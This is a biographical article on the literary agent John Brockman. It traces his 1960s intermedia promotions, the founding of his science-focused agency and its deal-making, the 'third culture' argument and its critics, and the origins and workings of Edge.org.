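# John Brockman: literary agent, founder of Edge.org and organiser of debates on science and AI

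## From underground film to a literary agency, 1964 to 1984

John Brockman (born 1941) is an American literary agent who has also been an art promoter, a business consultant and the publisher of a website for scientists. In 1973 he founded the agency that is now Brockman, Inc., and in 1997 he launched the website, Edge.org. A literary agent sells authors' books to publishers, so an agent who specialises in science helps to decide which researchers address the general public and how much financial backing they get. By 1983 Brockman represented two advocates of artificial intelligence and one of its best-known critics. Korek (2016) observed in *Agent Provocateur* that most of Brockman's authors are better known than he is. The critic Evgeny Morozov, who read Brockman's letters in several archives, doubted that the TED conferences or Wired magazine would have their present influence without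 the network that Brockman built. He wrote this in *Jeffrey Epstein's Intellectual Enabler*, a 2019 article in The New Republic prompted by Brockman's ties to the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Much of the record of Brockman's early career comes from Brockman himself, mainly from Edge's *About John Brockman*, the long biography in his online archive. Other people's accounts confirm a good part of his version but differ from it on several points, and he is the only source for some of the best stories.

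### What an agent does, and what cybernetics is

In February 1983 Brockman wrote to Esther Dyson, who edited an electronics newsletter, to suggest that she write a book, and he enclosed papers about his agency. Dyson's folder on him, listed as "Brockman, John" in the Online Archive of California's *Subject files* listing, holds the agency's standard contract and press cuttings, including Susan Chace's 1983 Wall Street Journal report *Publishers Rush To Software Books, Trying to Cash In on Computers*. Many of the cuttings carry the agency's letterhead, so Brockman's office presumably chose them.

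Under the 1983 contract, an author gave the agency exclusive charge of every literary right in the work, including film, stage, radio and television. The author wrote a proposal of four or five pages, an outline with about 100 words on each chapter, and one or two sample chapters. The agent offered these to publishers and negotiated the terms, keeping back any right the publisher did not need so that it could be sold to someone else later. The main goal was the advance, which a publisher pays before the book sells and then recovers from the author's royalties (a share of each sale). The agency collected the money, kept 15 per cent of anything earned in the United States and Canada, and passed on the rest. Abroad it took 20 per cent, which it split with a local agent. It also checked the publisher's royalty statements and monitored jackets and advertising.

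Cybernetics, which Brockman has called the most important scientific revolution of the age, is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book. Its central idea is feedback, in which the result of each action becomes the information for the next. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. A person reaching for a glass corrects the path of the hand in much the same way, and Wiener thought one theory could cover both. New York artists of the 1960s took from it the looser idea that organism and surroundings form one circuit, so a spectator is part of the work and an artist can design the whole loop of lights, sounds and reactions instead of an object to look at.

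### The film festival and the art events

Brockman took an MBA at Columbia Business School in 1963, served in the Army, and went into the leasing business in New York in 1964. He worked on Park Avenue by day and helped set up performances at night at St. Mark's Church-in-the-Bowery, which housed one of the first off-off-Broadway theatres. He also started a programme there of films by independent film-makers such as Albert and David Maysles and D. A. Pennebaker. According to the account on Edge, he asked the rector, Michael Allen, for permission. Elenore Lester, who profiled Brockman in the New York Times on 4 September 1966, wrote that he and an actor friend, Kevin O'Connor, proposed the idea to Ralph Cook, the director of the church's art programme. Both accounts may be true. But Lester also described a young man who knew almost nothing of media beyond the Wall Street Journal until he met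 O'Connor, which fits poorly with Brockman's later claim that he first encountered cybernetics in 1963, at a university conference with the composer John Cage.

The success of the screenings brought him to Jonas Mekas, the leader of New York's underground film movement, who had founded a showcase called the Film-Makers' Cinematheque. Mekas wanted to give some thirty artists, dancers, poets and film-makers a modest sum each, on the sole condition that their pieces include cinema, and he asked Brockman to produce the result. The New Cinema Festival ran through November 1965. The New Yorker's reviewer found multiple screens, moving slides, hand-held projectors and screens made of balloons, and thought the experimental films then showing at the Museum of Modern Art old-fashioned by comparison. (Howard Junker, in The Nation, put the number of events at a couple of dozen. Lester called the festival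 week-long, which was simply a mistake.)

The bill included USCO, short for "Us Company", a collective whose leading members were the poet Gerd Stern, the engineer Michael Callahan and the painter Steve Durkee. Stern later explained that their shows multiplied images and sounds until the audience reached overload, then cut to a single looping line on an oscilloscope, which moved for fifteen minutes over a low hum. The group had added the second half because the first had frightened too many people when shown by itself.

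Mekas dismissed Brockman over the festival, and their accounts differ. Brockman says on Edge that Mekas left for a month in Lithuania on the opening day, returned on the last evening to a lobby full of television cameras, and handed him a note saying that his services were no longer required. But in a Village Voice column of 18 November, excerpted in Warholstars' *Expanded Cinema Jonas Mekas*, Mekas was already reporting on festival evenings by Jack Smith and John Vaccaro, which he could hardly have done from Lithuania. Warholstars' *Expanded Cinema* reproduces a 2014 email in which Mekas wrote that Brockman's ideas about promoting the series differed so much from his own that he had to let him go. There is little dispute that Brockman wanted a larger public and a wider range of art than underground film, and that he paid attention to marketing.

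He used the word "intermedia" for the wider range of events that mixed film, sound, light and live performance. Iztok-Zapad's *John Brockman*, a publisher's biography, credits him with coining the word, but his own archive now credits him only with starting to use it in 1966, the same year as the poet Dick Higgins. He told Lester that an audience could not escape from an "intermedia kinetic environment" as it can from a play, because the environment surrounds the audience and does without language. By then Amos Vogel, the director of the New York Film Festival, had hired him to develop special programmes. Four of the festival's 27 special events that September were intermedia.

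Brockman recalls that in 1965 Cage invited him and a few other young people to a series of dinners at Higgins's house, where Cage cooked mushrooms and talked about Wiener, Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information, and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. McLuhan held that electric technology had moved the human nervous system outside the body, and Cage concluded from this that everyone now shared one mind. One night Cage took Wiener's *Cybernetics* out of his briefcase and gave it to Brockman. According to *The World Mind That Came In From The Counter Culture* (Mejias, 2014), a portrait that draws on Brockman's recollections, the two never spoke again, and a friend had to explain to Brockman that this was Zen. Brockman later spent two days reading and underlining the book with Stewart Brand, who was then preparing the first *Whole Earth Catalog*, an illustrated guide to tools and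 books for the counterculture.

Two friends of Wiener, the Harvard biophysicist Arthur Solomon and Walter Rosenblith of MIT, who would write an afterword to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, had also read about the festival. They asked Brockman to bring a group of artists to Cambridge for a two-day seminar. Stern, Callahan and the composer Terry Riley went. The scientists included the AI pioneer Anthony Oettinger and Harold Edgerton, the inventor of stroboscopic photography. Brockman regards the seminar as the first event of its kind. According to Mejias, Brockman first saw a computer at MIT in 1965, a huge machine behind a glass screen with men in white coats around it. If that was on the same trip, the visit was arranged quickly, because the New Yorker notice that had caught the scientists' attention came out only on 4 December.

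Edgerton's strobes were also used at The World, a discotheque in a disused aircraft hangar at Garden City, Long Island. Its owner, the Broadway producer Michael Myerberg, asked Brockman to turn the space into an intermedia environment, and Brockman brought in USCO to build it. Three camera operators filmed the dancers and mixed the pictures live on a big screen. The projector was an Eidophor, in which an electron beam draws the image on a rotating, oil-coated disc and a 2,500-watt lamp projects it. Films ran on either side, and Callahan controlled nineteen slide projections from a console he had built largely from scrapped IBM computers. Andy Warhol was to lend his name but withdrew a week before the opening in a dispute over money. Life magazine put the club on its cover on 27 May 1966. Life's writer described the new clubs as an outgrowth of tamer ones, although the archive on Edge includes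 the claim that The World was "the first discotheque".

### Consulting, a film campaign and three books

Companies began to pay for the same skills. Scott Paper wanted a multimedia show to rouse the sales force for a sanitary towel, and Brockman asked for $15,000, a large sum for someone with no consulting experience. Sales then rose, according to a passage from a Wired profile that he quotes on Edge, but the passage gives no figures. He and USCO also produced a report for General Electric on a seminar about lighting. They printed it on plastic sheets and put them inside a giant light bulb with an adjustable strobe, on the theory that executives fall asleep over ordinary reports.

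Brockman is the only source for his most remarkable commission. He says he wrote to President Nixon in the early 1970s, after the Ford and Rockefeller foundations had rejected one of his proposals as brainwashing, and within days was at the Pentagon discussing heroin on nuclear submarines with the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He says that the White House hired him to advise on the problem, that security prevents him from giving details, and that people who ask about results should consider how many submarines have blown up lately. He also misnames the president's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, as Evelyn Woods. Later profiles, such as Dazed's *John Brockman*, routinely mention the Pentagon work but cite no other witness.

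There is better evidence for Brockman's work on "Head", the 1968 film starring the pop group the Monkees. Its makers, Bert Schneider and Bob Rafelson, hired Brockman and Stern to advise on selling it. Stern confirmed this in an oral history, adding that they were paid "royally" and that Brockman came away with a yellow Jaguar. Brockman mentions a fee of $1,500, in cash and in advance, though he also speaks of vast sums later. For the campaign, he filmed his own head for a minute at 16 frames a second instead of the usual 24, so that his occasional blink looked slightly wrong. Every few seconds the title flashed up in silence. To make the poster, he played the film on a television, photographed the screen and cropped the picture. He had no other role in "Head", which failed. Brockman says that Schneider had wanted it to fail, and had privately told him that his job was to finish off the Monkees.

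Macmillan published his first book, *By the Late John Brockman*, in January 1969. It opens with the sentence "Man is dead", by which it means the individual self that supposedly stands apart from the world and observes it. The critic Richard Kostelanetz, an admirer, explained that the book takes information theory as a model for all human experience. On that view there is no observer behind the messages, and describing reality also invents it. Each leaf has one paragraph, printed on one side only, and some of the text is quoted from writers such as McLuhan, Wittgenstein and Beckett. Georg Diez of Der Spiegel judged that the book made Brockman briefly known before readers forgot it, and an Amazon reviewer found it impenetrable. The two sequels were *37*, on Heisenberg's principle of indeterminacy, and *Afterwords* (1973), on the limits of language. The last proposition in *Afterwords* is that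 nobody knows and you can't find out. Brockman then announced that he had stopped writing, but he edited a volume on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson in 1977 and co-wrote *The Home Computer Handbook* a year later.

### How the agency began

In 1973 he went to a conference at the Esalen Institute, a centre for the counterculture on the Californian coast. The conference, called AUM (American University of Masters), was about *Laws of Form*, a work on logic by G. Spencer Brown. Brockman says he was a late replacement for the physicist Richard Feynman, who was in hospital. The people he met there, including Bateson, had all written books, some of them bestsellers, but none had an agent. Several asked him to represent their books because he knew how to do business. He became an agent by selling a book idea for one of them, the dolphin researcher John Lilly.

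That is the usual story, and it makes sense, because he had found a set of authors with an audience and no one to bargain for them. Edge also tells a more romantic one. In 1964 he noticed the young writer Katinka Matson in the second row at St. Mark's, learned that her father was a distinguished literary agent, and knew what he had to do. She joined the agency in 1975 and became his wife and business partner. The firm's name was older than the business. In 1966 the New Yorker credited "John Brockman Associates and USCO" with an installation at the Jewish Museum.

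Ten years later, the agency had about two hundred clients. Its January 1983 list includes the physicists Fritjof Capra and Heinz Pagels, the biologist Lynn Margulis and Bateson's estate, but also a hockey writer, several cookery authors and the pornographic actress Seka. It also includes Brockman himself, as an "epistemologist". Three people on the list matter for the later debates on AI. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck were writing *The Fifth Generation*, about Japan's plan to build intelligent machines, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had written *What Computers Can't Do*.

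### The software boom

Brockman bought one of the first IBM personal computers in 1982 and decided that the people who wrote programs for it needed agents. "A computer program is no different from a book," he told the trade paper ISO World in January 1983. "It just happens to run on a machine." He argued that American copyright law protects whatever a person writes, on paper or on a disk, so a programmer owns a program as a novelist owns a novel. Publishers should therefore lease particular rights, pay a royalty on each copy and leave every other right with the author, rather than buy a program outright for a flat fee, as they were used to doing with software for their own offices.

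Software companies disagreed. Bill Gates of Microsoft and Mitch Kapor of Lotus told Brockman that their business was more like a factory. The comparison mattered legally, because copyright in work done by an employee normally belongs to the employer. Brockman's scheme suited freelance programmers with a finished product much better than salaried teams. Even his client David Bunnell, the publisher of PC World, told Lawrence Magid of InfoWorld that few book companies would do well in software, because some did not understand how it differs from books. In March 1983 Brockman predicted that bookshops would be the most important outlet for personal software within a year, but they never were.

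Brockman persuaded the publisher Simon & Schuster to distribute WordVision, a $49.95 word processor, to bookshops. He says he also licensed the program Typing Tutor III to the company for a million dollars with a single telephone call. Wired mentioned that sale, but only Brockman gives the price. An auction for a series of PC World books is much better documented. Seven publishers took part, Warner Books dropped out at $775,000, and Simon & Schuster won at $800,000. In his press release, Brockman called the whole amount a guarantee. A trade newsletter reported it as a $600,000 advance plus $200,000 for production costs.

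Brockman's most famous sale was the *Whole Earth Software Catalog*, in which Brand proposed to cover computer programs as he had earlier covered tools. Brockman sent out a short proposal, and an editor at Doubleday made a pre-emptive offer of $1 million, meant to secure the book without an auction. Brockman hung up on him. Fifteen minutes later the editor rang back, and Brockman accepted $1.3 million. At the agency's standard 15 per cent commission, the extra $300,000 brought Brockman $45,000 and Brand $255,000.

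The final price is not in doubt. Chace reported it in 1983, and it appears again in *Nimble Deal-Maker For Stars Of Science* (1997), a New York Times profile that Edge reprints. The account of the telephone call comes from Brockman, but Chace called the sum a "winning bid", which suggests that other publishers also made offers. She may not have been wholly impartial, because the agency's client list for that January includes a journalist named Susan Chace, with two books on the IBM PC. Inc. magazine called the advance the largest ever for a trade paperback, a paperback sold mainly through bookshops. The record applied only to that category, since the reprint rights to a Judith Krantz novel had sold for $3.2 million. Some in the industry doubted that Brand knew enough about computers, and others doubted that any book could keep up with the market.

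Brockman boasted to Wired that he had cornered the computer-book market in 1983 and 1984, and the magazine said his sales in 1983 alone were reportedly $20 million. The three contracts that Chace credited to him, with Doubleday, Simon & Schuster and Harper & Row, total about $2.8 million. He may well have made the remaining sales, since publishers were buying so many how-to books, but nobody has itemised them.

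In November 1984 he and the software publisher Doug Carlston sponsored the first Hackers' Conference, which Brand organised. Brand remarked there that information wants to be expensive because it is so valuable, but also wants to be free because the cost of getting it out keeps falling. Brockman has complained ever since that people remember only the second half. His living depended on the first, so it was awkward when, in 1986, he had to ask Viking to withdraw his next book, *Einstein, Gertrude Stein, Wittgenstein & Frankenstein*, from the shops. The reporter James Gleick had noticed that parts of it closely resembled an article of his own. Brockman admitted that he should have credited Gleick. He blamed a young assistant he had asked to finish some of the chapters, and called the episode the worst moment of his life.

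## The "third culture": the idea and the book business behind it

After the software boom, Brockman concentrated on scientists, and by the end of the 1980s he was known for winning them advances of several hundred thousand dollars. In September 1991, in a short essay for his newsletter, already called Edge, he claimed that scientists who write for the public were taking over the role of literary intellectuals. He called these scientists the third culture. The essay grew into a book, *The Third Culture*, which Simon & Schuster published in 1995. Longer versions of the essay ran in the Los Angeles Times, the New Statesman and the Copenhagen newspaper Information, according to the book's acknowledgments, now on Edge.org.

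### Snow's third culture and Brockman's

The phrase came from C. P. Snow, an English physicist and novelist. In *The Two Cultures* (1959) Snow described literary intellectuals and scientists as two groups separated by a gulf, and recalled with disbelief that in the 1930s literary people had begun to call themselves "the intellectuals", as though there were no others. In 1963 he added a second essay predicting that a third culture would close the gap. He was thinking mainly of social historians, sociologists, economists and others who study how people live, and who need to talk to scientists to do their own work. Brockman's introduction to the 1995 book, which Edge reprints as *The Emerging Third Culture*, leaves these people out and summarises the prediction, not quite accurately, as literary intellectuals being on speaking terms with scientists. Brockman also admits that social, behavioural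 and anthropological scientists are largely missing from his book.

Brockman openly borrowed Snow's phrase without the prediction. Snow wanted scientists and literary intellectuals to talk to each other, and both would have kept their standing. In Brockman's version, the gap between the two cultures remains, and the literary side loses its audience because scientists talk to the general public instead, "taking the place of the traditional intellectual" in showing people who and what they are.

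Kevin Kelly's *The Third Culture*, a 1998 essay for the journal Science, stretched the term further, applying it to a culture of nerds who value new experiences over rational proof. Brockman's account of how he wrote his own essay also changed. In 1995 he thanked six people for helpful comments, among them the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The Long Now Foundation's *Edge Question 02016* (2016), which carries an introduction by Brockman, describes the essay as a manifesto and a "collaborative effort". It adds Richard Dawkins, Jared Diamond, Stuart Kauffman and Nicholas Humphrey to the names, and omits the cultural historian Russell Jacoby, whom Brockman had thanked in 1995.

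### Does the argument work?

Brockman starts with the grievance that the literary intellectuals of the 1930s shut out Einstein, Bohr, Heisenberg, von Neumann and Wiener. He says that scientists made a poor case for the importance of their work, and that when Arthur Eddington and James Jeans did write for general readers, the self-appointed intellectuals ignored them. In his account, the intellectuals' successors went on writing "comment on comments" until they lost sight of the real world.

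Brockman names no critic or magazine that dismissed science, so his charge is hard to check. One literary scholar, John Carey, the Merton professor of English at Oxford, did agree with him. Carey compared Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* with stories by Martin Amis, and called Dawkins's book the work of an instructed imagination and Amis's stories the work of an uninstructed one. The comparison appears in *New Instant Science!* (Turney, 1996), a sceptical article by a historian of popular science at University College London. But Carey made it in the preface to his own anthology of science, which is also evidence that literary people read science. In 2000 Frank Schirrmacher, co-publisher of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, went further and announced that the paper's arts pages would become the central organ of the third culture.

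Brockman's next claim, that scientists now address the public directly, is true, but they had long done so. He himself cites Eddington and Jeans. Turney adds the International Scientific Series, which T. H. Huxley, John Tyndall and Herbert Spencer launched in 1871 and which published more than a hundred titles over forty years. *Laboratories against the literati* (2000), Marek Kohn's profile for The Independent, cites J. B. S. Haldane and Julian Huxley, British biologists who wrote popular books in the 1930s and 1940s. Brockman told Kohn that the Pelican paperbacks of that period were mere popularisation, whereas his authors write for their peers in other fields. If the physicist Brian Greene wants biologists to read him, he has to drop the jargon, which lets the public follow him too.

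That is a real distinction, but it doesn't fit the essay, in which the scientists speak to the general public and "avoid the middleman". The computer designer Daniel Hillis gave what may be a better reason for thinking the books were new. He said that many scientists write them because certain kinds of ideas cannot get published within the scientific community. Turney thought this too strong but accepted that some authors used popular books to air unorthodox views. If so, the books gave those views an outlet that the journals did not, and their authors also avoided review by the journals' referees.

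Brockman cited the bestseller lists as proof that the public wanted third-culture books. Sceptics replied that people bought the books without reading them. He disagreed and took the sales as evidence of a hunger for ideas, but sales figures cannot show who finished a book. Turney reported that the astronomer George Smoot got $400,000 for *Wrinkles in Time*, which sold fewer than 20,000 hardback copies in the United States. In a letter to the Times Higher Education, Brockman disputed both figures but gave no others, saying that confidentiality prevented him from disclosing the advance. He did point out that Dawkins's *Climbing Mount Improbable* had just reached first place on a London list and that Daniel Goleman's *Emotional Intelligence* had been on the lists for months. Two bestsellers don't refute Turney's complaint that not many scientists can write books that sell.

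Brockman's conclusion that scientists are the new public intellectuals rests on his definition of an intellectual as "a synthesizer, a publicist, a communicator" who shapes the thoughts of a generation. Jacoby had complained in *The Last Intellectuals* (1987) that such people were dying out and that bloodless academics were replacing them. Brockman answered that scientists had taken over the role. A widely read scientist fits his definition, but so does a widely read novelist or historian, and nothing in his argument shows that one has to displace the other.

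Turney also questioned scientists' authority to explain what the facts mean for human life, because their interpretations are coloured by personal values like anyone else's. His example was *The Physics of Immortality* by the cosmologist Frank Tipler, "a monumentally silly book" that Brockman had sold to Doubleday. He thought the best books on the human genome project came from writers with some distance from the research, who could judge its worth coolly. Brockman asked in reply whether readers would be better off with writers like Turney than with Dawkins or Gell-Mann, although his own introduction had praised science journalists as notable thinkers.

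### Synthesis or takeover

The theory is openly elitist. Brockman wrote that a small number of people have always done the serious thinking for everybody else, and that this role was now passing from one such group to another. He told Der Spiegel more bluntly, "I'm not interested in the average person." This elitism fits poorly with an argument that relies on the public's appetite for ideas.

In *The Éminence Grise*, the same interviewer, Diez (2014), objected that an idea meant to synthesise the sciences and the humanities really describes the victory of the hard sciences over the soft. Brockman had said nearly the same himself in the 1991 essay, where he wrote of replacing the literary intellectuals and never of joining them. The objection has more force against later descriptions of the third culture as a bridge. A 2017 profile in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, which Edge reprints as *The golden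 bridge*, took a similar view. It said that Brockman's dislike of the traditional intellectual elite, which "may well be mutual", did nothing to narrow the gap that the third culture was supposed to overcome. But it also said that he had largely won, since neurology, genetics and computing now supply public debate with answers to many philosophical questions.

In a 2000 article, the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek described a power struggle between postmodern cultural studies and the third culture's popularisers over who would hold the position of public intellectual. He attacked the first as relativists and the second as objectivists, and offered psychoanalysis in the tradition of Jacques Lacan as the way out. Bruce McConachie, who quotes the article in a chapter on cognitive studies and cultural history, observes that Žižek needed both camps to look extreme to make his own option seem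 necessary. Žižek still accepted Brockman's main premise, that there is a single position of public intellectual and that scientists were serious candidates for it.

Brockman stood by his argument despite such complaints. Edge's *The New Humanist* (2002) repeats the opening of the 1995 introduction almost word for word, but changes "in the 1990s" to "today" and misdates the original essay to 1992. The main new element is the title, which claims for scientists a name that had belonged to the other side. He used the plural, *The New Humanists*, for an anthology the following year.

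### The 1995 book

*The Third Culture* has 23 contributors: seven physicists, nine biologists, four computer scientists, two psychologists and Dennett. Lynn Margulis is the only woman. Over three years Brockman recorded conversations with each of them about their own work and one another's. He cut out his questions and edited the tapes into continuous narratives, which the speakers checked and sometimes revised. He called the result an oral history and warned that none of it represented the scientists' writing. But his online archive describes the chapters as essays, and when Turney called the book a collection of interviews, Brockman listed that among the errors.

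Its liveliest quarrel is about how far competition between genes explains the history of life. Dawkins holds that natural selection ultimately acts on genes, which survive by building bodies that reproduce well. George Williams, another contributor, had laid much of the groundwork for that view, and Dennett defended it. Gould and Niles Eldredge disagreed. They argued from the fossil record that species stay much the same for long periods and change in comparatively short bursts, a pattern they named punctuated equilibrium. Gould also held that selection can act on whole species, and that accident and the constraints of bodily design explain a good deal that Dawkins and Dennett attribute to adaptation.

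Brockman's method lets the reader hear five of the leading figures in this dispute in plain speech, rude remarks included, without a journalist to soften them. But Brockman states that their comments on other scientists are general and were not made in response to the text, so Gould is not answering the chapter in which Dawkins sets out his case. The book also omits the interview questions, so readers can't see what prompted a remark. Brockman thought the third culture's strength was that it could tolerate disagreement about which ideas to take seriously. The book supports that view, but it gives the reader little help in deciding who is right.

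### How the agency sold science

The essay and the book helped to advertise a business that sold books very quickly. *The Hustler* (Brown, 2007), a Guardian profile reprinted on Edge, quotes a client who said that Brockman liked proposals of about two pages and went straight to auction. He would ring from Fifth Avenue to say that one publisher had bid $100,000, report fifteen minutes later that a rival had bid $125,000, and go back to the first for $150,000. If a book did not sell within a week, the client said, the author could forget about selling it. Tom Standage of The Economist sold his first book through Brockman on the strength of a single paragraph. When Kohn asked if it was fair to criticise the agency's sketchy synopses, Brockman called it a "fair compliment" and asked why he should give lazy people too much to do.

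Brockman also sought out authors himself. Twice in a couple of hours he told Brown, who was there to interview him, "you ought to write a book about that". He tried to get a quick book proposal out of every science story on the front page of the New York Times. A front-page story could therefore lead to a large cheque for a reporter who was also his client, and Brown thought this tempted reporters to exaggerate. Gina Kolata of the Times had a book contract the day after her front-page report on a possible cure for cancer. There was an outcry, and the book never appeared.

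The other half of Brockman's method was selling foreign rights. The agency's 1983 contract had already reserved every right that a publisher did not need, and science books sell abroad more easily than most non-fiction because their subject is the same in every country. By 2001 the agency had its own stand at the Frankfurt Book Fair, where publishers trade translation rights. "When we hit Frankfurt, it's show time," Brockman says in Edge's *Der Geist zu Geld macht* (2001), a German profile. Two years earlier he had sold world rights to a book by Greene for $2 million.

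The Science Masters series took this furthest. Brockman devised it with the British publisher Anthony Cheetham as a set of short, non-technical books, and it began to appear in 1994. He chose twelve scientists who had each already written a big book on their subject, and licensed all twelve titles as a package to 26 publishers around the world, according to his archive on Edge. Ten more authors joined later. A publisher in a small country could get Dawkins, Dennett and Richard Leakey in one deal, and an author could earn from many translations of a short book on familiar material. Turney wrote that the series had sold in 18 languages, which Brockman corrected to 24. Two of the first titles, Dawkins's *River Out of Eden* and Ian Stewart's *Nature's Numbers*, reached the 1996 shortlist for Britain's Rhône-Poulenc science book prize. Turney objected that scientists who trade on their expertise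 tend to write the same book repeatedly, and a series that recruits authors because they have already covered the subject does little to prevent that.

Brockman's science clients have included Dawkins, Dennett, Diamond, Greene, Gell-Mann, the cosmologists Martin Rees and Alan Guth, the geneticist Craig Venter and the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman. His standard was not uniformly scientific. He represented both John Maddox, a former editor of Nature, and Rupert Sheldrake, whose first book Maddox had suggested in an editorial was fit for burning. He also sold *The Bible Code*, whose author, Michael Drosnin, claimed to find predictions of modern events in every seventh letter of the Hebrew Bible. Such books make the client list a less reliable guide to who is doing serious thinking.

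### Who gained from it

Several deals with big advances fell through. Bantam paid Gell-Mann $500,000 for *The Quark and the Jaguar*, but rejected the manuscript when it came in late and got its money back. Brockman resold the book to W. H. Freeman for a reported $50,000. He later pointed out that it did well and that fourteen translations had appeared or were on the way. Guth also lost a contract, worth $250,000 according to Turney, because he had not delivered on time.

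When a published book sells too few copies to cover its advance, the publisher normally takes the loss. Standage said that Brockman thinks he has failed if a book earns out its advance and pays royalties, since that means he could have got more from the publisher at the start. The size of his deals therefore reflects editors' hopes for the books more than how widely they were read.

It is less clear whether the money reached ordinary scientists. Kohn thought the agency had established a genre in which a few authors became rich and the rest earned enough to make writing worthwhile. Brown thought almost everyone outside the top group made very little. Neither gives figures for a typical client, so it is impossible to tell which of them is right.

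Brockman had a commercial interest in the idea. He earned commission on many of the people he was calling the new intellectuals, and Die Welt, in an article on Edge (2000), called the third culture his brand name. When the Los Angeles Times printed excerpts from the essay in November 1991, he left his current clients off the list of examples in *Tracking Emergence of Third Culture Thinkers* "to avoid impropriety" and named people such as Gould, Carl Sagan and E. O. Wilson. He dropped this rule for the book four years later. In its introduction, he disclosed that some contributors were clients, without naming the clients, and added that most of the scientists he represented were not in the book.

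The Science Masters series increased his stake, because it gave him business with scientists he did not represent, including Gould. Turney claimed that the main names in the book had also signed up for the series. Brockman replied with a list of twelve of the book's 23 contributors who he said had not, but he did not rule out the other eleven. The twelve included Rees and Lee Smolin, who both later wrote for the series, and Brockman's own archive now lists Rees among the original Science Masters authors.

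None of this makes the argument false, and Brockman never hid what he did for a living. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung defended him by arguing that Edge, the third culture's website, has too few readers to launch a bestseller. But an agent sells books to editors, and Edge needs to reach only a few hundred of them to help him do that. People in the trade rarely criticised him openly. Brown found that those who resented Brockman ridiculed him only off the record, because they might one day need to deal with him.

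Brockman's son Max, who started in the back office drafting contracts and selling foreign rights, has run the agency as chief executive since 2012, according to Duotrope's *Max Brockman*, an entry in a directory for writers. Margo Beth Fleming, a former editor, has led it with him as managing director since 2022. Katinka Matson is still president. Duotrope's *Katinka Matson* lists her as a co-founder of the agency in 1973, but according to Brockman's archive, he founded it alone and hired her two years later. In February 2026, *Reports Detail How Literary Agent Brockman Connected Epstein With Scholars* (Hershberger, 2026) still described John Brockman as the leading agent for science and technology writers, though in the past tense.

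## Edge.org: its discussions, its yearly question and its money

Brockman took the format of Edge.org from a discussion club he had started in New York in 1981. The club's motto came from an art project that had failed.

### From the World Question Center to Edge

The conceptual artist James Lee Byars, Brockman's neighbour and friend, kept only four books at a time and thought it foolish to look for a society's knowledge by reading a whole library. In 1970 he planned a shortcut called the World Question Center. He would gather the hundred most brilliant people in the world in a room, lock the doors and have them ask one another the questions they were asking themselves. He expected this to produce a synthesis of all thought. According to Brockman's account in Edge's *John Brockman Online Digital Archive*, Byars telephoned the hundred people he had chosen to ask for their questions, and seventy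 hung up.

By 1971 the two men were taking walks in Central Park during which they spoke only in questions. They condensed their notebooks into a privately printed book of a hundred sentences, one to a page. One of them, "Which questions have disappeared?", became an Edge Question thirty years later, almost unchanged.

Brockman founded the Reality Club with the physicist Heinz Pagels, executive director of the New York Academy of Sciences. Until 1989 it met once or twice a month in boardrooms, artists' lofts and Chinese restaurants. A member presented a rough draft of new work, knowing that the others would challenge it, sometimes rudely but not personally. People joined by invitation only. The club's motto repeated Byars's plan nearly word for word but left out the locked doors. Its more than 75 speakers included the feminist Betty Friedan, a Zen master, an avant-garde playwright and several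 poets, as well as scientists such as Edward Feigenbaum. Many of them would not have met Brockman's later definition of a third-culture thinker, so the club became narrower when it went online.

Brockman says he incorporated the Edge Foundation, the nonprofit behind the site, in 1996 and launched the site in 1997. Some writers confuse the two dates. Heffernan (2026), for example, dates Edge to 1996 in *The billionaires' eugenics project*, which is right only for the foundation. Other sources support the 1997 date for the site. The New York Times ran an article on the "on-line salon" at the end of December 1997, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in a May 2019 tribute that Edge had been running for twenty-two years.

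### Invitations, replies and the yearly question

Brockman's stated test for contributors was whether their creative work had "expanded our notion of who and what we are", which left the choice to him. By 2019 the site listed more than 900 people. It typically published essays or long filmed interviews in which a researcher explained recent work without jargon, and other contributors could then object.

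An exchange from 2007 shows the tone of Edge's discussions. The physicist Freeman Dyson had written that Darwinian evolution, based on competition between species, ended about ten thousand years ago, when humans began to reorganise the biosphere. Brockman invited him and five other scientists to his farm in Connecticut to discuss this. Richard Dawkins, who was not there, emailed that Dyson had committed "a classic schoolboy howler", because natural selection works through competition within a species. Dyson replied that established species change very little and that the big steps come when new species appear. This is a respectable view, close to the one Stephen Jay Gould had defended in Brockman's 1995 book. But it does not address Dawkins's objection, which was to Dyson calling competition between species Darwinian. The chemist Robert Shapiro then suggested that humans would soon decide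 which species exist, and the group moved on.

The yearly Edge Question was more orderly. The first, in 1998, was "What questions are you asking yourself?", the question Byars had asked over the telephone. Most later ones asked for answers instead. Contributors were asked to name the most important invention of the past two thousand years (1999), something they had changed their minds about (2008) and a scientific idea ready for retirement (2014). The 2015 question was about machines that think. Brockman said that a good question should have many answers, all grounded in experience but bigger than any one experience. In 2018 he asked for "the last question" and ended the series.

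The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, a former client, recalls in *My Dinner with Jeffrey* (Rushkoff, 2026) that Brockman first emailed the question to perhaps thirty people with all their names visible, among them the musician Brian Eno, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos. Nobody was supposed to reply to the whole list. Rushkoff thinks the names were there to show each recipient what impressive company they would be in. This was a simple and effective remedy for Byars's problem of people hanging up, since people are less likely to ignore a question when they can see who else has been asked.

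The question for 2006, "What is your dangerous idea?", followed the usual pattern. Invited contributors wrote short essays, which Edge published free online, and a selection came out in paperback under the same title in 2007. Steven Pinker wrote the introduction and Dawkins the afterword. Both were clients of the agency, so a single email had led to a news event, a book and some publicity for two of its leading authors. The foundation also benefited, reporting about $1.48 million in income from a "book contract" in its tax filings between 2005 and 2017.

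The short essays had room for an idea but little evidence, and contributors answered Brockman rather than each other. Brockman had called these contributors the new public intellectuals, but he also restricted their subject matter. Evgeny Morozov answered the question every year from 2010 to 2013 and then stopped because, as he wrote in The New Republic, Brockman insisted that contributors keep away from politics.

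### Master classes and dinners

Morozov distinguished between a public Edge, which included the website, and a private one for members of Brockman's network, which included the dinners, conferences and private jets. He thought the network became more valuable to Brockman when its members dealt with each other without him, and that it attracted more people the more varied it was. Billionaires could feel better read, and scientists could meet potential funders.

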